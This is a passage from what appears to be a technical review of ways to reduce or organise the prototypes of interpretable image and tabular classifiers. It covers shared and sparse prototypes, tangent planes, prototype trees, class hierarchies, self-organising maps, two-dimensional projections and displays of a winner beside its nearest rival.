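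Sharing prototypes between classes reduces the number of pictures without reducing the number of connections between pictures and classes. Suppose each of 200 species uses ten prototypes. If the prototypes are class-specific, there are 2,000 pictures, each connected to one species. If the species share 200 prototypes, there are only 200 pictures but still 2,000 connections, so each picture is connected to ten species on average.

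For classes to share prototypes, a shallow network needs a decision rule other than winner-takes-all, because a winning prototype that belongs to two classes doesn't determine which one to predict. Classification-by-components (CBC) allows sharing, but on MNIST sharing alone didn't reduce the number of prototypes needed. When only the presence of a component could count as evidence, Saralajew and colleagues' model was less accurate with 20 components than GLVQ was with 20 class-specific prototypes.

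This is probably because their components were whole images. A picture of a seven does little to identify the other nine digits except by its absence, whereas a corner or a loop can be part of several digits. Small patches are therefore a better first choice for reducing the number of prototypes by sharing them.

### Making the weights sparse

PIPNet uses more prototypes than ProtoPool, but over 99 per cent of its weights are zero, so a reader needs only about ten prototypes to follow a prediction. Only four of these count towards the predicted class. The builder sets an upper limit on the number of prototypes, and any prototype whose weights are all zero drops out of the model. Of 768 prototypes, 495 remained on CUB and 172 on a set of 37 cat and dog breeds.

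Ordinary training would leave many small weights that serve no purpose. Nauta and colleagues give the example of three classes that score 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1. The usual softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the second class 98 per cent. Removing the weights behind the score of 2.1 would raise that probability by only 1 percentage point, so ordinary training does little to remove them.

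During training, PIPNet therefore replaces each score $s$ with $\log(s^2+1)$ before applying softmax. This makes large scores much smaller, and the second class now gets only 85 per cent. Reducing the score of 2.1 to zero would raise this to 93 per cent, so removing the unnecessary weights lowers the training loss. After training, the network uses the plain scores again.

For the birds, PIPNet has 768 × 200 weights, of which 0.7 per cent are not zero. That leaves about 1,075 connections, or five per species, and each remaining prototype is connected to about two species. For the cats and dogs, there are about as many non-zero weights as prototypes, so nearly every prototype is connected to a single breed. PIPNet can share prototypes between classes, but it reduces how much there is to read mostly by cutting connections.

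Saralajew and colleagues object to making weights sparse without also controlling their size. They argue that PIPNet confused two tanager species with similar heads but differently coloured wings because its enforced sparsity made the shared head component more relevant to one species than to the other.

They add that if the weights of each class had to add up to 1, the result would probably have been a tie. A tie would reflect the fact that the heads don't distinguish the two species, but it still wouldn't identify the bird. That requires a component for the wings, which a model that is too sparse may not have. Requiring positive weights to add up to 1 also greatly reduced accuracy on the birds. Before making a model sparser, a builder should list the pairs of classes that are easiest to confuse and check that each pair still has a component that tells them apart.

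Nauta and colleagues tested their method only in deep networks, but the formula $\log(s^2+1)$ would work just as well with a shallow network's similarities, provided the weights can't be negative. In a shallow CBC, the weights can get very small but never reach zero. After training, the builder can set the smallest ones to zero, rescale the rest of each reasoning vector to add up to 1 and measure accuracy again. The number of pictures falls only if a component loses its weights in every class, because the reader has to know what a component looks like if even one class uses it.

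### Making each component do more

The planes of variations described earlier let a single component match many versions of a digit. Saralajew and colleagues tested them in shallow networks on MNIST. These are the accuracies with 20 components, or two prototypes per digit for GLVQ:

| Model | Single images | Planes with 12 directions |
|---|---|---|
| RBF network with free weights | 92.2% | 97.8% |
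| Revised CBC | 87.4% | 95.9% |
| Original CBC | 81.8% | 95.0% |
| GLVQ | 80.5% | 94.1% |
| Positive reasoning only | 77.3% | 92.1% |

These are very large improvements for the same number of components, but each component is now 13 images instead of one. The whole model has 260 images, or 203,840 numbers, compared with 15,680 numbers before. If the display shows each direction both added to the base image and subtracted from it, the 20 components need 500 pictures.

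It is therefore fairer to compare the planes with 260 ordinary prototypes than with 20. If the error falls at a steady rate between the GLVQ model with 20 prototypes and Voráček and Hein's model with 4,000, then 260 prototypes would reach about 92 or 93 per cent accuracy. GLVQ with planes reaches 94.1 per cent. This crude estimate suggests that much of the improvement may come simply from storing more images.

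The planes still have an advantage for a reader who wants to follow one decision, because the nearest point on a plane is a single picture. The reader needs the 12 directions only to understand everything the component could match.

Planes also make complicated decision rules less necessary. With single images, CBC is 6.9 percentage points more accurate than GLVQ, but with planes the difference is only 1.8 points. To understand CBC, a reader has to study 800 weights as well as the pictures, whereas GLVQ adds only a class label for each plane. GLVQ with planes is probably the better choice for most purposes. It also has stronger robustness guarantees. Saralajew and colleagues could prove for 63.7 per cent of the test images that GLVQ with planes classified them correctly and would still do so after any change of up to 1 in Euclidean distance. For CBC with planes, they could prove this for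 none of the images, which they attribute to the looseness of their proof. When they attacked the two models, both held up well.

A builder doesn't have to use 12 directions. Because the directions are at right angles to each other, the squared tangent distance is

$$d_T^2(x)=\lVert x-w\rVert^2-\sum_{j}\big(W_j^{\mathsf T}(x-w)\big)^2,$$

where $W_j$ is the $j$th direction. Each direction takes its own amount off the squared distance to the base image. Suppose an input has a squared distance of 50 to the base, and three directions take off 30, 8 and 1. The squared tangent distance is 11, and without the third direction it would be 12. The builder can average these amounts over the training examples, remove directions that contribute little and measure accuracy again. This could leave many components with far fewer than 13 images.

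Bien and Tibshirani needed no additional images because their version of the tangent distance applies the same known variations to every prototype. The reader learns the list of variations once, in words, and then looks at one picture per prototype. This only works if the builder knows which variations don't matter, which is realistic for handwriting but less so for steroid profiles.

### What decision trees gain from richer splits

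Decision trees can also have fewer tests if each test can make a more complex split. Upadhya and Cohen (2026), in *Literati*, search for trees whose tests can divide a feature's range at several points instead of one and send each resulting band to either branch. Each test still uses a single feature, so it can be drawn as a strip with coloured bands.

In the earlier example of a blood value that is normal between 3 and 7, an ordinary tree needs two tests and three leaves, while a tree with richer splits needs one test and two leaves. The reader sees two thresholds in both trees, so the number of leaves exaggerates the saving, much as "20 components" understates the 260 images.

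The saving is real if high and low values both require the same further tests. Suppose any abnormal value requires five more tests. An ordinary tree has to repeat those five under both "low" and "high", for 12 tests in all. The tree with richer splits sends both bands down the same branch, so it needs only six tests with seven thresholds.

To prevent the tests from becoming too complicated, Upadhya and Cohen minimise

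$$\text{errors}+\sum_v\big(\lambda+\alpha K_v\big),$$

where $K_v$ is the number of thresholds in test $v$. The tree pays $\lambda$ for every test and $\alpha$ for every threshold. They also limit the depth of the tree and the number of thresholds per test. On 24 datasets, their trees were more accurate than those of other leading methods, on both the training and the test data. Their search finds the best possible tree, but in practice they restrict it to a selection of promising thresholds, so a better tree with other thresholds could exist.

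These results are for tabular data and don't involve prototypes, but their way of counting applies well to shallow networks. Bien and Tibshirani's penalty is the same for every prototype, so a plane with 12 directions would be penalised only as much as a single image. A builder could instead add a penalty of $\lambda$ for each base image and $\alpha$ for each direction.

On MNIST, GLVQ makes 195 mistakes per 1,000 test images with single images and 59 with planes. The planes' 240 directions therefore prevent 136 mistakes, an average of 0.57 each, and are worth including only if the builder thinks preventing 0.57 mistakes per 1,000 images justifies giving the reader another direction to inspect. Penalising each direction also lets the number of directions vary between digits. A plane for the digit one, which varies least, would probably keep only a few of its 12 directions, while a plane for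 the digit two might need them all.

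## Ways to organise a large set of prototypes

If removing more prototypes would make a model too inaccurate, people can still read it in parts. A map of the prototypes, or a display of the few that matter for one decision, leaves the classifier unchanged. A tree, a hierarchy or a learned projection changes how the model classifies, so the builder has to train a new model and measure its accuracy.

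### Trees of prototypes

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, a deep prototype network with a prototype at every branching point of a decision tree. An image goes right if any of its patches resembles the prototype and left if none does.

During training, each image goes both ways in different proportions. If $d$ is the distance in the latent space from the prototype to the closest patch of the image, the share that goes right is

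$$p=\exp(-d),$$

and the rest goes left. A perfect match sends the whole image right, and a distance of about 0.69 splits it evenly. To find how much of the image reaches a leaf, one multiplies the shares along the path. Each leaf has a learned probability for every class, and the prediction is the average over all leaves, weighted by how much of the image reaches each one. This soft routing lets training adjust the prototypes in small steps, because a slightly different prototype gives a slightly different output.

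A soft tree is hard to read because every prototype affects every prediction. Nauta and colleagues therefore simplified theirs after training. A tree of height 9 begins with 512 leaves and 511 prototypes. After training on the 200 bird species in CUB, most leaves either predicted a single species or gave all species almost the same probability (0.5 per cent each). The researchers removed every leaf in which no species exceeded 1 per cent, along with the prototypes that no longer separated any leaves. This cut the number of prototypes by 60 per cent and changed accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. They then replaced each remaining prototype with the nearest patch from a training image, which had no noticeable effect on accuracy.

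The last step is to make the decisions hard, so that each image follows a single path. One method chooses the leaf that receives the largest share of the image, and the other goes right at each test where $p$ is above 0.5. The two can choose different leaves. For example, if 55 per cent of an image goes right at the root and a second test then splits that share into 33 and 22 per cent, while the other 45 per cent goes left to a single leaf, the first method chooses the leaf with 45 per cent and the second chooses the one with 33. On the birds, the first method gave the same answer as the soft tree for 99.9 per cent of the test images, and the second did so for 98.7 per cent.

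| Model | Data | Prototypes | Most prototypes in one decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 200 bird species | 2,000 | 2,000 | 79.2% |
| ProtoTree | 200 bird species | 202 | 9 | 82.2% |
| Five ProtoTrees combined | 200 bird species | 1,008 | 45 | 87.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 196 types of car | 1,960 | 1,960 | 86.1% |
| ProtoTree | 196 types of car | 195 | 11 | 86.6% |

ProtoTree's higher accuracy on birds may come from its deep network rather than its tree. The network was larger than ProtoPNet's and had already been trained on photographs of plants and animals.

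The number of prototypes can't fall much further. A tree with one leaf per class has one fewer branching point than classes, so 200 species need at least 199 prototypes and 196 types of car need 195. Taller trees ended up at nearly the same size. A bird tree of height 11 began with 2,047 prototypes and kept 207. A tree of height 7 has only 128 leaves, too few for 200 species, and its accuracy was 41.8 per cent.

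### What a tree leaves for the reader to do

A tree removes most of the comparisons needed to follow one decision. The average path for a bird had 8.3 prototypes, and the shortest had three. A tree also makes errors easier to locate. When Nauta and colleagues inspected one, they found that it used a green leaf in the background to distinguish a gray catbird from a black tern, and they could identify the prototype responsible.

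Someone who wants to understand the whole model must still study about 200 pictures, and some are harder to understand than class-specific prototypes. Nauta and colleagues found that prototypes near the root were sometimes unclear, probably because a single patch has to divide a large group of species in two.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tested this with 15 people, who saw prototypes for ten classes of everyday objects and guessed which class they belonged to. The participants were right 98 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet and 55 per cent with ProtoTree. The researchers remark that the prototypes on the path to "snowmobile" suggested an aeroplane until the last one, which showed snow. The test shows that a path describes a class poorly, although it puts a tree at a disadvantage, since the tree's early prototypes separate groups of classes and don't have to identify any one of them.

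The reader also has to judge at each step whether the prototype is present, and it isn't always obvious why a prototype matched. In one photograph of a tree swallow, a prototype could have matched either the bird's white chest or a curved branch. A reader with an independent 90 per cent chance of judging each step correctly would follow an eight-step path correctly only 43 per cent of the time. Printing $p$ at every step prevents these mistakes, although it doesn't explain the match.

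The routing rule would also work in a shallow network, but the builder would have to rescale the distances first. A pixel distance of 10 gives a $p$ of 0.00005, which would send almost every image left. Small patches are a better choice than whole images, as they are for sharing prototypes between classes, because a tree of whole images would probably split off one digit at a time and have long paths.

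### Hierarchies of classes

A hierarchy organises prototypes by groups that people already know, such as vehicles and animals. *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (Hase, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduces HPnet, which arranges 15 ImageNet classes in a taxonomy. Each group has its own set of prototypes, with eight for every class or subgroup directly below it. One set separates animals from vehicles and other broad classes, another separates primates from other animals, and a third separates capuchins from orangutans and gibbons. The network multiplies the probabilities along each path down the taxonomy and chooses the class with the highest product.

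Each prototype only has to distinguish between the classes in its group. One ambulance prototype responded to lettering, and it also matched a wine bottle and an assault rifle. This doesn't necessarily cause an error, because the network uses that prototype only to tell ambulances from pickups and sports cars. The display should therefore always name the group next to the picture, because a reader who didn't know the group would reasonably object that wine bottles have lettering too.

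A hierarchy reduces the number of prototypes someone must view to follow one decision, but slightly increases the number in the whole model. Suppose 1,000 classes form ten groups of ten subgroups, with ten classes in each subgroup, and every group, subgroup and class has two prototypes. The model then has 20 + 200 + 2,000 = 2,220 prototypes, compared with 2,000 without the hierarchy. Someone following one path views 20 prototypes on each of three levels, or 60 in total. They can stop earlier if they only need to know the group or subgroup.

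On the 15 classes, HPnet was 82.6 per cent accurate. Hase and colleagues give two figures for the version without a hierarchy, 81.6 and 80.7 per cent, so the hierarchy did not reduce accuracy. HPnet can also assign an unfamiliar object to a broad class. It did this correctly for 62 per cent of images from classes it had never seen, where guessing would have achieved about 17 per cent. The flat version did nearly as well, at about 60 per cent, when the researchers added up its probabilities within each broad class. The hierarchy's main advantage is therefore that it can show why HPnet classifies a forklift as a vehicle, which is mostly because of its wheel.

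Larger hierarchies have been less accurate. Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues (2024), in *What Do You See in Common?*, organised 190 bird species by their evolutionary tree, which has 184 branching points. On these birds, HPnet was 36.2 per cent accurate and their own network, HComP-Net, was 70.0 per cent accurate. PIPNet, which has no hierarchy, reached 83.4 per cent. One likely reason is that errors add up over many levels. A model that made the right choice 97 per cent of the time at each of ten levels would get the species right only 74 per cent of the time.

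HComP-Net also starts with ten prototypes for every species and every branch, which makes 3,730. Ten per species without a hierarchy would be 1,900.

### Broad prototypes that are too narrow

A prototype for a broad class can mislead readers by matching only some of its members. Manogaran and colleagues give the example of a cat family made up of lions and bobcats. One prototype that responds to a mane and another that responds to a spotted back will together recognise every image, but neither shows what the two species have in common, so a reader who sees the mane under "cat family" will draw the wrong conclusion.

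HComP-Net checks for this by multiplying together a prototype's best match scores in each species of the group. Three scores of 0.9 give a product of 0.73, but if one of the species matches at only 0.1, the product drops to 0.08. Training encourages each prototype to match every species in its group and none in the neighbouring groups. The network also learns which prototypes to flag as too narrow. On the birds, it flagged about 17 per cent, and these matched the same part of the bird much less consistently than the others did.

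Manogaran and colleagues deliberately kept flagged prototypes in the classifier so that the network stays accurate even where a group has no visible feature in common. A display that left these prototypes out would hide evidence that the network uses, so it would be better to show them with a label such as "matches lions only".

The display also doesn't name the common feature, so readers have to describe it themselves. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) criticises hierarchical prototype models for this. The descriptions in Manogaran and colleagues' figures, such as "long tail", are the researchers' interpretations.

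In a shallow network, whole-image prototypes for a broad class such as cats would nearly always be too narrow or too blurred, because no single picture resembles both a lion and a bobcat pixel by pixel. A hierarchy should work better for tabular data. For example, a steroid model could first separate carcinomas from benign tumours, using prototypes that show the general pattern of each, and then distinguish between kinds of benign tumour.

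### Self-organising maps

If the classes have no natural hierarchy, the builder can place similar prototypes next to each other. Kohonen's self-organising map does this on a grid. Nova and Estévez count it as a relative of LVQ, but it normally trains without class labels. Each grid cell has a reference vector. For every training example, the method finds the cell with the nearest vector and moves that vector towards the example. It also moves the vectors of neighbouring cells, by a smaller amount.

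Suppose three cells in a row have the values 1, 2 and 6, and the example is 3. The middle cell is the closest. If it moves halfway to the example and its neighbours move a quarter of the way, the new values are 1.5, 2.5 and 5.25. Because the neighbours move too, cells that are close together on the map become similar. The steps and the neighbourhood shrink during training, so the map gradually stops changing.

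One can organise a trained classifier's prototypes by training a self-organising map on them and placing each prototype in the cell whose vector matches it best. The display should show the prototypes themselves, with their class labels, because the map's own vectors are often blends of neighbouring prototypes and the classifier doesn't use them.

This arrangement is useful for finding faults. A model with 160 prototypes has 12,720 pairs that could be duplicates, but on a 10-by-16 grid with one prototype per cell, only 294 pairs share an edge. A seven labelled "one" would also stand out among correctly labelled sevens.

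A flat map can't preserve all the distances between prototypes, however. At most three points on it can be equally far from each other, while many more prototypes with 784 pixels can be. The map has to place some of these closer together than others, and the reader may mistake this for a real difference. The cells are also evenly spaced, which hides large gaps between prototypes. Two similar prototypes can even end up on opposite sides of the map.

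A builder can check for these distortions with the original distances:

- Shade the edge between two cells according to the distance between their prototypes, so that a dark edge marks a gap.
- List each prototype's five nearest prototypes in the input space and count how many are close to it on the map. If there are only one or two, its position means little.
- Draw a line between any two very similar prototypes that the map has separated.
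- Train the map several times. If two prototypes are neighbours in only one of the runs, their closeness is probably an accident.

### Two-dimensional projections

A self-organising map shows which prototypes are alike but not where the borders between classes run. To draw the borders on a flat surface, the classifier itself can work in two dimensions. Ghosh, Tino and Bunte (2020), in *Visualisation and knowledge discovery from interpretable models*, describe versions of LVQ that learn a matrix $\Omega$ together with the prototypes and use the distance

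$$d^2(x,w)=\lVert \Omega x-\Omega w\rVert^2 .$$

If $\Omega$ has two rows, it maps every input and every prototype to a point on a plane. For 32 steroids, each row has 32 weights. The weights are trained to separate the classes, and the classifier measures distance only on the plane, so the straight borders in the picture are exactly the ones it uses. A more flexible version measures distance on the plane differently for each class, which allows curved borders.

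Training with the two-row limit is more faithful than training an ordinary model and flattening it afterwards, but it can reduce accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues point out that some loss of information is inevitable if the data need more than two or three dimensions. One of their datasets has 13 measurements for 303 people, of whom 139 had heart disease. Patients were easy to tell apart from healthy people, but the four categories of patients were very difficult to separate. If such categories overlap on a plane, the cause could be the limit to two dimensions or the measurements themselves. Training a model without the two-row limit helps to tell which, because if that model separates the categories much better, two dimensions are too few.

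Even an accurate projection can make very different inputs look the same. Suppose $\Omega$ keeps the first two of three features and ignores the third. The inputs (2, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 50) then fall on the same point, and the second could coincide with a prototype in the display even though no training example resembled it. The display should therefore also show the input's distance to the nearest training example, measured over all the features, and flag the distance if it is unusually large.

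The prototypes can also be misleading, because training doesn't correct their values in directions that don't affect the distance. A prototype that started as random numbers may therefore still look partly random after training. Starting from averages of real examples reduces this problem.

Each axis needs an explanation too, because it mixes many features. A bar chart of the axis's weights shows which ones. But the axes can be rotated as freely as the directions in a plane of variations, so there is no reason to treat an axis as a natural property such as "severity".

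### Showing the winner and its nearest rival

For a single winner-takes-all decision, the display needs to show only the input, the nearest prototype, and the nearest prototype of any other class. GLVQ compares the input's distances to a similar pair of prototypes in training, but uses the correct class instead of the predicted one. The coloured comparison of pixels described earlier can go between the pictures.

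A caption should state what the figure leaves out. For a model with 2,000 prototypes, it could read: "1,998 prototypes not shown. None from another class is closer than the rival." If the software has found the right two prototypes, this is enough to establish the decision, but it would not be under a weighted rule, as the penguin example in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* showed. *ProtoSolo* (2025) criticises deep networks that add up many prototypes because the reader can't tell which one was decisive, and proposes using a single prototype instead.

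The two distances also show how secure the decision is. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) credits Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann with showing that the difference between them gives a lower limit on the change needed to alter the class. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the limit is half the difference. In the example with A1 and B1, the input (2, 2) is 1.41 from A1 and 2.24 from B1, so no change smaller than 0.41 can alter its class, and the border is in fact 0.5 away.

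The nearest rival isn't always the likeliest alternative. Take a model with one feature, an input at 4, and three prototypes:

| Prototype | Position | Distance from input | Change that would give the input this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A (winner) | 5.0 | 1.0 | None |
| Class B | 5.5 | 1.5 | Up by more than 1.25 |
| Class C | 2.4 | 1.6 | Down by more than 0.3 |

The display would name B as the rival, although a much smaller change leads to C. The limit of 0.25 is still correct, because it holds for every class. Voráček and Hein give methods for computing the exact smallest change, and the display could use these to show the class across the closest border as well.

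Someone who sees only winners and rivals may never see a badly trained or wrongly labelled prototype until it decides a case. The software can record which prototypes have been displayed, so that a reviewer can check the others separately. A map is a convenient place to mark them.

The table matches each arrangement to the question it answers best.

| Arrangement | Question | What the reader sees | What the display must add |
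|---|---|---|---|
| Winner and nearest rival | This decision | Two prototypes beside the input | How many prototypes are missing, and the class across the closest border |
| Tree | This decision | One path of prototypes | The similarity at each step, and how often the single path agrees with the soft tree |
| Hierarchy | This class | What sets a class apart from others in its group | The name of the group, and labels for prototypes that match only part of it |
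| Self-organising map | The whole model | All prototypes, with similar ones together | The real distances between neighbours, and links between similar prototypes that are far apart |
| Two-dimensional projection | The whole model | All prototypes and the borders between classes | The weights behind each axis, the accuracy lost, and a warning for unusual inputs |
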